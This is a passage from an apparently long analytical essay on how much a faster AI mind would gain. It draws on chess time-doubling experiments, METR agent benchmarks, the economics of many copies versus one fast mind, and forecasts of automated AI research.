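| 50 | 35 kilowatts | 6 kilometres |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 300 metres |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 30 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 700 megawatts | 30 centimetres |

At k = 10,000, the speed at which Bostrom's emulation writes a thesis in an afternoon, the machine has to fit into a large hall and use as much electricity as several thousand homes, which looks possible. At k = 1,000,000, it would have to fit into a box the size of a microwave oven and use the output of a large power station, and no known cooling could keep it from melting. Each doubling of k doubles the power and halves the machine's maximum width, so the heat per unit of volume grows 16-fold.

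The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumptions. A biologically detailed emulation could need thousands of times more computing, and better chips could use much less power for the same computing. The distance limits are probably too strict, because only neighbouring neurons need to exchange signals that quickly. Signals between distant parts of a brain already take several milliseconds. But because heat grows with the fourth power of speed, even a thousandfold saving in power would raise the feasible speed less than sixfold.

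Present networks would limit an emulation's speed long before the speed of light did. In Erdil's model, a message takes about one microsecond to travel from one GPU to the next. If an emulation had to wait for one such message per millisecond of brain time, its k couldn't exceed 1,000 even if the computing took no time. Combining results from many chips takes tens of microseconds, which would lower the limit to between 10 and 100.

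### Gwern's case for much more speed

Language models have more room to speed up than emulations, because nobody has to preserve how they work now. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern starts from a demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model ran on Cerebras chips at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a task in 1.5 seconds. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if the same task could eventually take 10 milliseconds, about as long as a virtual-reality headset takes to update its image when the wearer moves.

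Gwern lists ten ways to make models run faster. Some reduce the number of tokens. For example, a programming language designed for models rather than people could fit a whole program into a handful of tokens. Developers could also train a model to reason more tersely, or to do most of its reasoning without writing it down. Other methods reduce the computation per token, for example by removing layers or storing the weights less precisely. The rest concern hardware: higher clock speeds with better cooling, chips built around a single model, and circuits that use light.

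These savings multiply, so the total is more plausible than it sounds. Going from 1,500 milliseconds to 10 requires a 150-fold speedup, which three independent improvements of about 5.3 times each would provide. But the improvements may not be fully independent. A model with fewer layers may need more tokens to get the same answer, and at some point its answers will get worse. Gwern suggests running ten such models in parallel and picking the best result, which helps only if there is a way to identify it.

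In February 2026, Willison reported that the start-up Taalas had released a chip with the weights of a small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, permanently wired into its circuits. The chip generates 17,000 tokens a second. The simple version of Erdil's formula gives a maximum of 966 for a model of that size on H100s, so that maximum reflects the type of chip rather than a physical limit. However, the Taalas chip can't run any other model, its weights are aggressively compressed, and a model that small is far from doing everything a person can do.

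Other developers are trying to avoid generating one token at a time. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many at each step, so it can take far fewer steps than there are tokens. Willison timed DiffusionGemma, a free diffusion model from Google, at more than 500 tokens a second on Nvidia hardware.

Gwern argues that no law of nature limits thought to human speed, and that people who picture a future AI should imagine the headset instead of a chatbot slowly typing. Gwern also doubts that anyone would need a complicated program written in 10 milliseconds rather than 50. The exceptions are contests such as trading, where a firm that is a nanosecond faster than its rivals can win most of the trades, and rock-paper-scissors, where a robot hand with a good enough camera can win every round by waiting to see what its opponent is about to play.

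## What extra thinking time buys

A fast mind that keeps to the usual deadline has more time to think. Chess gives the cleanest measurements of what longer thinking is worth, because testers can double a program's time and leave everything else unchanged. In a game with a fixed clock, this has the same effect as doubling the program's k. (Chess programs are anytime algorithms, like the delivery van's route planner.)

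Chess players' ratings use the Elo scale. As *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of ten to one. More generally, if a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, a lead of D points gives an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means scoring about 64%, and a lead of 800 points means scoring 99%.

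### Doubling a chess program's time

In *Doubling of time control*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, a tester had the program Komodo 9.3 play itself, with one copy getting twice as much time as the other. The tester ran eight matches, doubling both copies' time from each match to the next.

| Time compared with the start | Points from this doubling | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 144 | 144 |
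| 4 times | 133 | 277 |
| 8 times | 112 | 389 |
| 16 times | 101 | 490 |
| 32 times | 93 | 583 |
| 64 times | 73 | 656 |
| 128 times | 59 | 715 |
| 256 times | 51 | 766 |

Every doubling helped, but the eighth was worth only about a third as much as the first.

rebel13.nl's *Experiments* found the same pattern with another program, Stockfish 9. A doubling was worth 109 points when the slower copy had 15 seconds for 40 moves, and 45 points when it had 20 minutes. The second figure comes from only 100 games, so it could be off by about 40 points either way.

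The Stockfish tests also show that adding up the gains from separate doublings overstates the total gain. The first three doublings add up to 286 points (109 + 94 + 83), but when a copy with eight times as much time played the original directly, it led by only 253. Komodo's lead in a direct match across all eight of its doublings would probably be less than 766 points.

Extra time seems to be worth less when a player can't see the whole board. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested the program Obscuro at this game with between a sixteenth of a second and four seconds per move. As thinking time increased, Obscuro's score against a version with half the time fell from about 56% to 52%. The six doublings add up to about 207 Elo points, compared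 with 656 for Komodo's first six. Luck may explain part of the difference, since even the better player sometimes guesses wrong about where the hidden pieces are.

### What a thousandfold speedup would add

A speedup of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings. The measurements already rule out the 1,440 points that Komodo would gain if every doubling added as much as the first. Adding two more doublings at 51 points each to the measured total gives 868. A curve that a forum member fitted to the same data in *Doubling of time control* gives about 838.

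The history of computer chess suggests a somewhat smaller gain. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that, among programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. That figure includes the effect of better programs, so it is probably too high for speed alone. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on 200 points for the same increase.

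| Basis of the estimate | Points from a thousandfold speedup |
|---|---|
| Komodo's first doubling, repeated ten times | 1,440 |
| Komodo's eight measured doublings, plus two at 51 points | 868 |
| The forum member's curve | 838 |
| Chess programs from 1957 to 2019 | 726 |
| The Deep Blue team's estimate | 600 |

In every row but the first, the fast copy would score between 97% and 99% against the original. Most of that advantage comes from the early part of the speedup. In the Komodo tests, the first 16-fold speedup added 490 of the 766 points, and the next 16-fold speedup added the other 276.

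Larger speedups are harder to estimate. The forum member's curve levels off at about 863 points, so going from k = 1,000 to k = 1,000,000 would add almost nothing. But the ceiling comes from the type of curve and from how its author adjusted it. An earlier version without a ceiling predicted a gain of 961 points after eight doublings, when the measured gain was 766. The adjusted version is much closer, though still about 20 points too high at the end.

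A better reason to expect a ceiling is that most experts believe perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw. If so, a nearly perfect player has few mistakes left to eliminate, and a faster opponent has few to exploit. Draws become more common as programs get stronger. Of 402 games in the finals of a tournament for top programs, which run on powerful hardware with plenty of time, 89% were draws, according to rebel13.nl.

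Ratings are also a poor measure of strength near that ceiling. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish project's wiki, reports that Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 rating points with one set of openings and by 72 with another, in matches with a minute per side. Kai Laskos, a TalkChess regular, had suggested that extra time would stop helping Komodo at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, but later abandoned the idea of such general limits. Laskos pointed out that a perfect program could have a lower rating than an imperfect one that was better at luring weaker opponents into mistakes.

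### People in slow and fast games

People have less room to vary their thinking time. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) lists typical times per player as three to five minutes for blitz, 10 to 25 minutes for rapid, and an hour or more for classical chess. A two-hour game allows 40 times as much thinking time as a three-minute one, or a little over five doublings.

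Within that range, extra time helps. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) shows that chess players blunder less often when they have more time left. Stronger players get a greater relative benefit, presumably because they know better what to look for.

In the same data, players who spend longer on a move blunder more often, most likely because they stop to think when the position is difficult. Comparing long thinks with short ones would therefore misleadingly make extra thinking look harmful.

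Time also changes which chess positions people are willing to play. According to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, players short of time do especially badly on complex decisions, so they choose safer moves. In longer games, players, especially top grandmasters, create and handle more complicated positions. Counting only mistakes would miss part of this benefit, because players with more time also take on harder problems.

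These studies show that people gain from more time, but they don't give a figure in points per doubling to compare with Komodo's. They also covered far less thinking time than a fast mind would have. At k = 1,000, a two-hour game would allow 2,000 hours of thinking, or a working year.

### Language models and visual mistakes

Language models can also think for longer by writing more reasoning before they answer, and many services let the user choose the amount. How much this helps depends on what the model is getting wrong.

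Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Of all the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text and symbols. (The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it isn't a fair sample of easy questions.)

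A likely explanation is that reasoning can correct only some kinds of mistake. A model can check a sum by working it out again from the numbers in the question. But if it is counting the steaming mugs in a picture and has missed the steam above one of them, counting again will give the same wrong answer unless something makes it look at the picture differently.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) supports this explanation. It classified the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models on a visual test. About 53% were mistakes about what was visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. Another 41% were failures to infer something the picture didn't show directly, and only 5% came from faulty abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. A majority vote does little to correct mistakes that so many models share.

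Some models remained far behind people on some tasks even at their highest effort settings. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* tested six models on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. The best, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% right, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, although it was among the strongest models at reasoning and coding. The test didn't include lower effort settings, so it doesn't show how much the extra reasoning helped. Newer models may do much better.

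A speed superintelligence would not have these weaknesses, since it could see as well as a person. But people have blind spots too, and the results suggest that running a mind faster would not remove its blind spots.

### Agents and people on the same budget

On longer tasks, people have tended to make better use of extra time than AI agents. METR's RE-Bench (2024) set agents and human experts the same AI research problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. (The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so nobody thought about one problem for that long without a fresh start.)

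METR (2026) has since proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR estimated how much human work it takes to improve the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. METR concluded that people need roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

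METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their solutions, so their horizons were zero. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4% improvement.

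The newer agents' gains rose roughly with the logarithm of their budget, so each doubling added about the same amount. METR estimates that people's gains rise in proportion to their budget, so each doubling doubles the improvement. On these trends, an agent can start well ahead, but people eventually overtake it as budgets grow.

METR explains the difference with a model of apple picking in which an agent can reach only the lower branches. It picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but once they are gone, neither more time nor another run helps it reach the rest. The agents' work fits this model fairly well. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them different combinations of a few settings, and the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". But the maintainer also liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which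 is the kind of improvement people often contribute.

The horizons are very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments also took up 70% to 90% of most agents' spending, so the curves show the effect of total spending rather than thinking alone. The human line describes the work of 38 contributors with different ideas, and one person thinking for longer might not match their progress.

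The results are also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and developers have released stronger models since. METR expects that agents' returns will eventually stop falling off faster than people's, and then the two lines will no longer cross. So the pattern describes a certain generation of agents and may not apply to a mind that could reach every branch a person can.

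### When time makes up for ability

Extra thinking time can sometimes make up for a lack of ability. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that picks its moves with a neural network. When it plays the network's first choice without looking ahead, its rating is 1,658. With 100,000 searches per move, which take less than five seconds, the same network reaches 3,251. The highest-rated human player was rated 2,872 in January 2020, according to *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020). Programs and people are rated on separate scales that are hard to compare, but a gain of 1,593 points is very large on either.

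Further searching soon became a poor substitute for better judgement, though. The last tenfold increase added only 137 points, so the network had already reached 3,114 with 10,000 searches. The same researchers trained a much smaller network to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches, the small network reached 2,873, well below what the full one achieved with a tenth as many. (The comparison is a bit harsh, because each search with the small network should take less time.)

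*Useful data* measures more directly how much extra time can make up for lower quality. When Stockfish 17 has ten seconds for a game, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long to play equally well, and when Stockfish 17 has a minute, it needs about 16 times as long. The tables stop at eight times, where Stockfish 14 was still behind, so the 16 appears to be an extrapolation. Still, the older program clearly needs a larger speed advantage to catch up when the better one has longer to think.

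This is probably because newer versions are better at ignoring bad moves, an advantage that builds up as they look further ahead. The same page lists how many positions each version examines to reach a given search depth from the start of the game. Stockfish 10 needs about 7 times as many as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 20, 21 times as many for depth 30 and 338 times as many for depth 49. Depth doesn't mean quite the same thing in both versions, so these ratios aren't exact measures of strength. But they show how a fixed speedup can more than make up for worse judgement on a short problem and fall far short on a long one.

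The evidence suggests that extra time can substitute for ability when a mind can already produce and recognise good ideas but has to search through many to find one. A chess program can use extra time this way because the rules of chess supply every legal move. Time helps much less when the mind has taken in the wrong facts, as with the coffee mugs, or when it doesn't produce the kind of idea it needs, as with the agents' apples and as would happen if Vinge's dog tried algebra.

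None of these tests gave a mind with human-level abilities years of subjective time on one problem. The chess programs had minutes or hours at most, and METR's agents had five days. METR's better-known "time horizons" don't provide this evidence either, because METR defines them by how long a task takes people, not by how long an agent can work on its own.

Longer periods could give different results because people learn as they work, while Komodo doesn't learn during a game. One of the contestants METR interviewed spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning how the program and the contest worked. A fast mind could spend that much time learning many times over. But neither contestant thought that experience had made new improvements quicker to find. Their tools and intuitions got better while the remaining ideas got harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

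## Whether many slow copies can replace one fast mind

A company that wants a year of thinking by next week could run one agent at 50 times human speed or 50 agents at human speed. Either way, it gets about 50 weeks of thinking. But 50 weeks of thinking by one mind can lead to a very different result from one week each by 50 minds, and forecasts of how much work AI will do often add up the hours without distinguishing between these cases.

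### What the headline totals add up

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* that the developer of a leading model in 2030 would have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million years. He expected each copy to run at five times human speed, taking human thought to be 380 words a minute, so 1.8 million copies could finish the work in 2.4 months. In *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, rosehadshar (2024) calculated that doing as much in that time would take about 40 million people working ordinary hours, which is more than all the software engineers in the world.

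But each copy does only one year of thinking in those 2.4 months. Suppose a proof would take one mathematician seven years, and each step depends on the one before. A single copy would need 17 months of real time to find it, and the other 1.8 million copies couldn't speed this up. Steinhardt also guessed that a copy could work for only several subjective days before somebody had to reset or redirect it, so it might not use even one year well.

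According to Steinhardt, a developer can replace r³ copies of a model with one that runs r² times as fast, which reduces total output by a factor of r. With r = 5, one copy replaces 125 and runs 25 times as fast as each of them. Since the original copies ran at five times human speed, the new one is 125 times as fast as a person. Steinhardt concluded that 360,000 agents could each do a year's work in three days.

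That conclusion requires 25 times as much hardware as the original forecast, because it fits the same amount of computing into three days instead of 2.4 months. The original hardware could run only 14,400 copies at the higher speed, instead of 1.8 million. Each would do a year's work in three days, and together they would take 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work.

Other forecasts combine number of copies and speed in different proportions. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasts that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Together they would do 50 million years of thinking per calendar year, or 50 years per copy. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that the company could deploy 7 million. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a newer estimate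 of nearly 2 billion agents worldwide, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. The number of agents alone is not enough to estimate how soon any of them would finish a long piece of serial work.

### Copies and speed in one formula

Economists use a number called the parallel exponent, λ, to describe how much extra workers help, and it can also be applied to copies of a digital mind. If one worker produces 1 unit a day, N workers produce N^λ units. λ is about 1 for peeling potatoes and 0 for knitting a single scarf. Research falls in between, partly because people working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery.

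Multiplying the workforce by k multiplies its output by k^λ, but making every worker and every tool k times faster multiplies output by k, whatever λ is. This is because the same people have the same ideas in the same order, and duplicate as much of one another's work, in 1/k of the time.

| Change | k = 50 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| k times as many workers, λ = 0.5 | 7.1 times the output | 32 times |
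| k times as many workers, λ = 0.75 | 19 times | 178 times |
| k times as many workers, λ = 1 | 50 times | 1,000 times |
| Everyone and everything k times as fast | 50 times | 1,000 times |

The last row holds only if no input stays at its old speed, and the example of Hutter's doctor and patient shows how strong a condition that is. If the workers speed up but their experiments don't, Amdahl's law reduces the gain. With λ = 0.5, a workforce at k = 50 loses its whole advantage over 50 times as many people once waiting takes up about an eighth of the original time. (This assumes that the extra people get their own laboratories, which they would need in order to produce 7.1 times as much.)

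### What the same money buys

The formula compares k times as many workers with workers k times as fast, but the two rarely cost the same, because a fast agent costs more per token and uses more tokens an hour. Willison (2026), in *7th February 2026*, recorded that Anthropic's fast mode launched with 2.5 times the speed at six times the price per token. An hour of fast mode therefore cost 2.5 × 6 = 15 times as much as an hour of the standard service, enough to run 15 standard copies for the same hour.

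In general, if an agent is s times as fast and costs m times as much per token, its competition is s × m ordinary copies. The two options produce the same amount when (s × m)^λ = s, which gives

λ = ln s / ln(s × m).

The copies produce more than the fast agent only if λ is above that value, which is about 0.34 at the launch price. With λ = 0.5, the 15 copies would do 3.9 times the work of one ordinary agent, compared with 2.5 times for the fast one.

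Prices have since moved in favour of speed. Anthropic now offers up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the standard price on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so the money for one fast copy buys only five standard-speed copies. Hanson assumed that an emulation's cost would rise at least in proportion to its speed. If it rose exactly in proportion, the fast mind would do more work than the slow copies at any λ below 1.

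| Terms | Speed | Price per token | Copies for the same money | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5 times | 6 times | 15 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, for programmers | 6 times | 6 times | 36 | 0.50 |
| Opus 5.5 fast mode, late 2026 | 2.5 times | 2 times | 5 | 0.57 |
| Steinhardt's exchange rate, r = 5 | 25 times | 5 times | 125 | 0.67 |
| Cost exactly proportional to speed | k times | same | k | 1 |

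These values slightly overstate how well the fast agents do. Anthropic notes that fast mode mainly speeds up writing rather than shortening the delay before the first token. If writing takes up 88.5% of the running time, as it seems to in the office tasks Cerebras tested, then writing 2.5 times as fast makes the whole task only 2.1 times as fast. The break-even λ for Opus 5.5 then falls from 0.57 to 0.52.

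However, the calculation leaves out the cost of having someone wait for the answer. If a programmer paid $100 an hour can't continue until the agent finishes, a quick answer may save more than the faster tokens cost. Four extra copies of the agent don't help that programmer unless the task can be divided.

### What λ is for research

Hanson discussed the value of λ while defending a forecast that emulations would arrive long before other kinds of human-level AI. Language models have since undercut that forecast, but the argument about research doesn't depend on it. He was answering people who imagined a million excellent AI researchers, each a hundred times as productive as an average one and running a million times faster than a human. They reasoned that since the field had only about a thousand average researchers, progress would be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of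 it would take a tenth of a second.

One of Hanson's replies was that a million minds at a million times human speed cost at least as much as a trillion at human speed, so an economy would have to grow enormously before it could afford them. Another was that research has diminishing returns. Hanson wrote that where people have measured it, progress looks more like the square root of the number of researchers, so λ is about 0.5. Hanson added that if progress rose in proportion to formal research, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, but there is little sign of that in the data.

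The reply about cost is the stronger of the two. If the speed of progress grows with the square root of research effort, a hundred billion times the effort would make progress about 316,000 times as fast. Diminishing returns alone would therefore stretch the three centuries of progress from a tenth of a second to about eight hours. A thousandfold increase in effort would still make progress about 32 times as fast, at least until ideas got harder to find.

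Hanson also wrote that doubling researchers' speed wouldn't come close to doubling useful innovation. The square-root relationship doesn't support that claim, because it comes from changes in the number of researchers, not their speed. Hanson's better reason is that most innovation happens outside formal research. If the people who build and use things still work at their old speed, an important input to innovation hasn't sped up.

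In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept diminishing returns but still expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They use λ = 0.75, so 100 times the effort gives about 30 times the speed. They also allow for ideas getting harder to find. By one estimate they cite, the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

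Their calculation has two steps. To make progress ten times faster at once, research effort must jump by a factor of 10^(1/λ), which is about 21.5. To keep it that fast while ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual 4%. Over ten years that multiplies it by another 29, for a total of about 620. The same method gives totals for other values of λ:

| λ | Initial jump in research effort | Total increase over the decade |
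|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Hanson's square root) | 100 times | 2,900 times |
| 0.75 (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 21.5 times | 620 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 290 times |

Even with Hanson's square root, a thousandfold increase in research effort over the decade would produce roughly 80 years of progress in ten. The choice between exponents of 0.5 and 0.75 therefore matters less than how much research effort grows. In their conservative scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to multiply research effort ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human researchers. That would be far more than enough in every row, provided that thinking can substitute for the other things research needs.

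The evidence on λ is limited. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by the economists Charles Jones and John Williams that puts it above 0.5, but say it is hard to estimate. Over the past century the number of researchers and the stock of technology both grew, so a slowdown in progress per researcher could come from duplicated work or from harder problems.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* would put λ close to zero. Using four lists of significant advances, they found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances stayed flat. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One had done a simple experiment on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and found each later publishable experiment much harder. A λ of zero implies that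 science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which the same reader doubted. Lists of great advances may also include only a limited number of entries per generation.

AI researchers might have a higher λ than human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse report an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent duplication is really a fall in average ability, because the most talented people go into research first. Copies of an AI would avoid this fall because they are all equally able. But they are also more alike than human scientists are, so they might duplicate one another's work more often.

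λ may also not stay constant as the workforce grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with a more pessimistic model, in which researchers do the easily divided tasks first and leave the serial ones for last. Progress then grows with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only 13 times faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, whereas a constant λ of 0.75 would make it almost 180,000 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear in this model. The historical increase was about 20-fold, so the data provide little evidence about which model is right for a ten-million-fold increase.

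### Whether insight is serial

In Trammell's model, a large enough group of researchers eventually runs out of work to divide. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that researchers can't divide the work of finding new ideas, because each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, then by Amdahl's law adding agents can make science at most ten times faster. A system that thought 100 times faster than a person could still get through a year of insights in a few days, a speedup Liang attributes to "clock speed, not parallelism".

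Most of Liang's mathematics concerns how much effort people must put in when agents do the work. Liang assumes that insight is serial and doesn't derive it from the model. Liang borrows one indirect argument for this from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that if extra people helped, AI companies would already have moved thousands of researchers onto their hardest problems. But a company might hold back for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power for those researchers' experiments.

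Liang's model of teams has more to say about copies. Suppose a project needs 5,000 days of work, and each member of the team adds half a day of coordination to the schedule. A team of n people then takes

5,000/n + n/2 days.

The best team size is 100 people, who finish in 100 days. With 200 people the project takes 125 days, because the extra coordination takes more time than the extra people save. Making the 100 people 50 times faster, meetings included, would cut the time to two days, which no number of ordinary people could match. *Superintelligence 5* observes that large organisations, including companies, governments and academic fields, tend to be slow compared with their members.

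Copies of an AI might coordinate with much less effort, since they start with the same knowledge and can exchange text instantly. If each copy added a hundredth as much coordination, the fastest team would have 1,000 members and finish in ten days, only ten times faster than before.

Liang's claim about insight also fails to separate finding a new idea from understanding it well enough to look for the next. Copies can help with finding ideas. Suppose a field needs ten breakthroughs in a row. A lone researcher spends an average of 12 months searching for each one, with the same chance of success every month, and then one month working out what it means.

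| Who does the research | Search per breakthrough | Understanding | All ten breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mind, k = 1 | 12 months | 1 month | 130 months |
| 50 copies, k = 1 | about a week | 1 month | 12.4 months |
| One mind, k = 50 | about a week | 15 hours | 2.6 months |

The 50 copies work 10.5 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of 0.6. With 1,000 copies, nearly all the remaining time is spent on understanding, and λ falls below 0.4. The copies remove most of the delay even though the chain of breakthroughs in this example is completely serial. But this works only if they search in different places. If all 50 think of the same ideas in the same order, the job takes 130 months again.

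A company could combine the two, using 50 ordinary copies for the search and a single fast mind to make sense of each result. It would also finish in 2.6 months. This would cost less than running the fast mind throughout, because the company would pay the higher price per token only for interpreting the results. Liang similarly thinks AI could best do science by having a few serial thinkers direct a large amount of routine work.

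Liang says the argument would fail if agents learned to generalise from their experience in the middle of a task, because they would keep turning novel decisions into routine ones. Liang considers this the most likely way for it to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no existing system did this. The argument would also fail if agents could explore and check new ideas without human help, which Liang thought plausible in mathematics and some kinds of engineering, where a machine can verify the result.

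### What copies do better

One fast mind can't easily match the variety of a group, because it can try only the approaches it thinks of. A single contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun might have run out of ideas even at k = 38, and so might 38 copies of that contributor. A company that wants variety has to train different models or give its copies different information and experience.

Steinhardt pointed out that copies with the same weights can each learn something different at the same time, average the changes and all receive the result. A million copies learning at human speed would accumulate about 2,500 years of experience a day. Epoch AI, which estimated that there could be 7 million digital workers, similarly noted that they could learn missing skills very quickly by pooling what each finds out on the job. A single fast mind can't gain experience this quickly when it comes from dealing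 with people, because customers don't reply any faster to a fast mind.

It is less clear how far pooled experience can replace a long stretch of thought. In a comment on rosehadshar's article, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested that serial thinking time might eventually limit learning, after which more copies wouldn't help. rosehadshar had heard this only about some mathematical problems and asked for examples of fields where it would happen.

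Copies are also becoming plentiful. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates how much agent work all the AI chips sold so far could do. The estimate compares the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 and has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 times, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian news site iXBT. The underlying index measures how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, so it reflects room for more copies rather than the speed of each one. The chips' raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have more and faster memory and better connections.

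Having 4.6 times as many agents would produce 2.1 times as much research if λ = 0.5 and 3.1 times as much if λ = 0.75. If the pace held, the number of agents would grow a thousandfold in about four and a half years. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, partly because the move to Blackwell was an unusually large step. In its model, the top Blackwell chip has eight times the capacity of the older H200, while the next generation multiplies capacity by only about 2.2. The index also measures potential capacity, and when Epoch AI ran the model Kimi K3 on the top Blackwell chip, the chip handled about half as much as the index implied.

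## How much faster AI research would go

People who accept that waiting slows down biology often make an exception for AI research. An AI experiment usually means training or testing a model, which takes chips and electricity but no mice, patients or particle colliders. The scarce resource is compute, the computing power available to run AI systems, train them and do experiments.

A discovery in AI research can also speed up the AI that made it, while a discovery about cells doesn't make biologists think faster. If an AI researcher halves the computation needed for each token, its owner can run it faster or run twice as many copies, and the next improvement may come sooner.

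According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, some observers think AI companies are on the way to fully automated research and a rapid acceleration. Others see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

Much of the dispute is about experiments, because they use most of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute on experiments in 2024 and only about 10% on final training runs. If its researchers had thought 50 times faster, they could have designed 50 times as many experiments but would have had no extra chips to run them on.

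### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) describes three imaginary AI companies. All three have the same total compute, equal to one H100 chip running for about 10 million years, but they differ in time, staff and talent.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
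| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Talent | all average for a leading AI company | mixed, with some of the best | all among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents one calendar year at a company staffed by 200,000 AIs that work 50 times faster than people. The company would own 10 million chips, like NormalCorp. But the AIs would experience that year as 50 years, and each chip would seem to them to do a fiftieth as much work per hour, so the table lists 200,000 chips for 50 years instead.

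Greenblatt and Lifland's factor of 50 includes a factor of about 3 for never stopping work and an allowance for better coordination, so the implied k is below 17. That may not be far off, since Ultrafast services already seem to work tens of times faster than people on tasks they can do.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, to match the algorithmic progress SlowCorp makes in its week. (Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get the same performance from less compute.) Over the whole year, NormalCorp would then make at least ten times as much progress as SlowCorp makes in its week, with the same total compute.

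The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp again multiplies the time by 50, increases the staff even more than the first step did, and improves the talent. If the first step is worth at least a factor of ten, the second should be too, unless extra thinking is much less useful just above the human level than just below it. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess for the second step is a factor of about 20.

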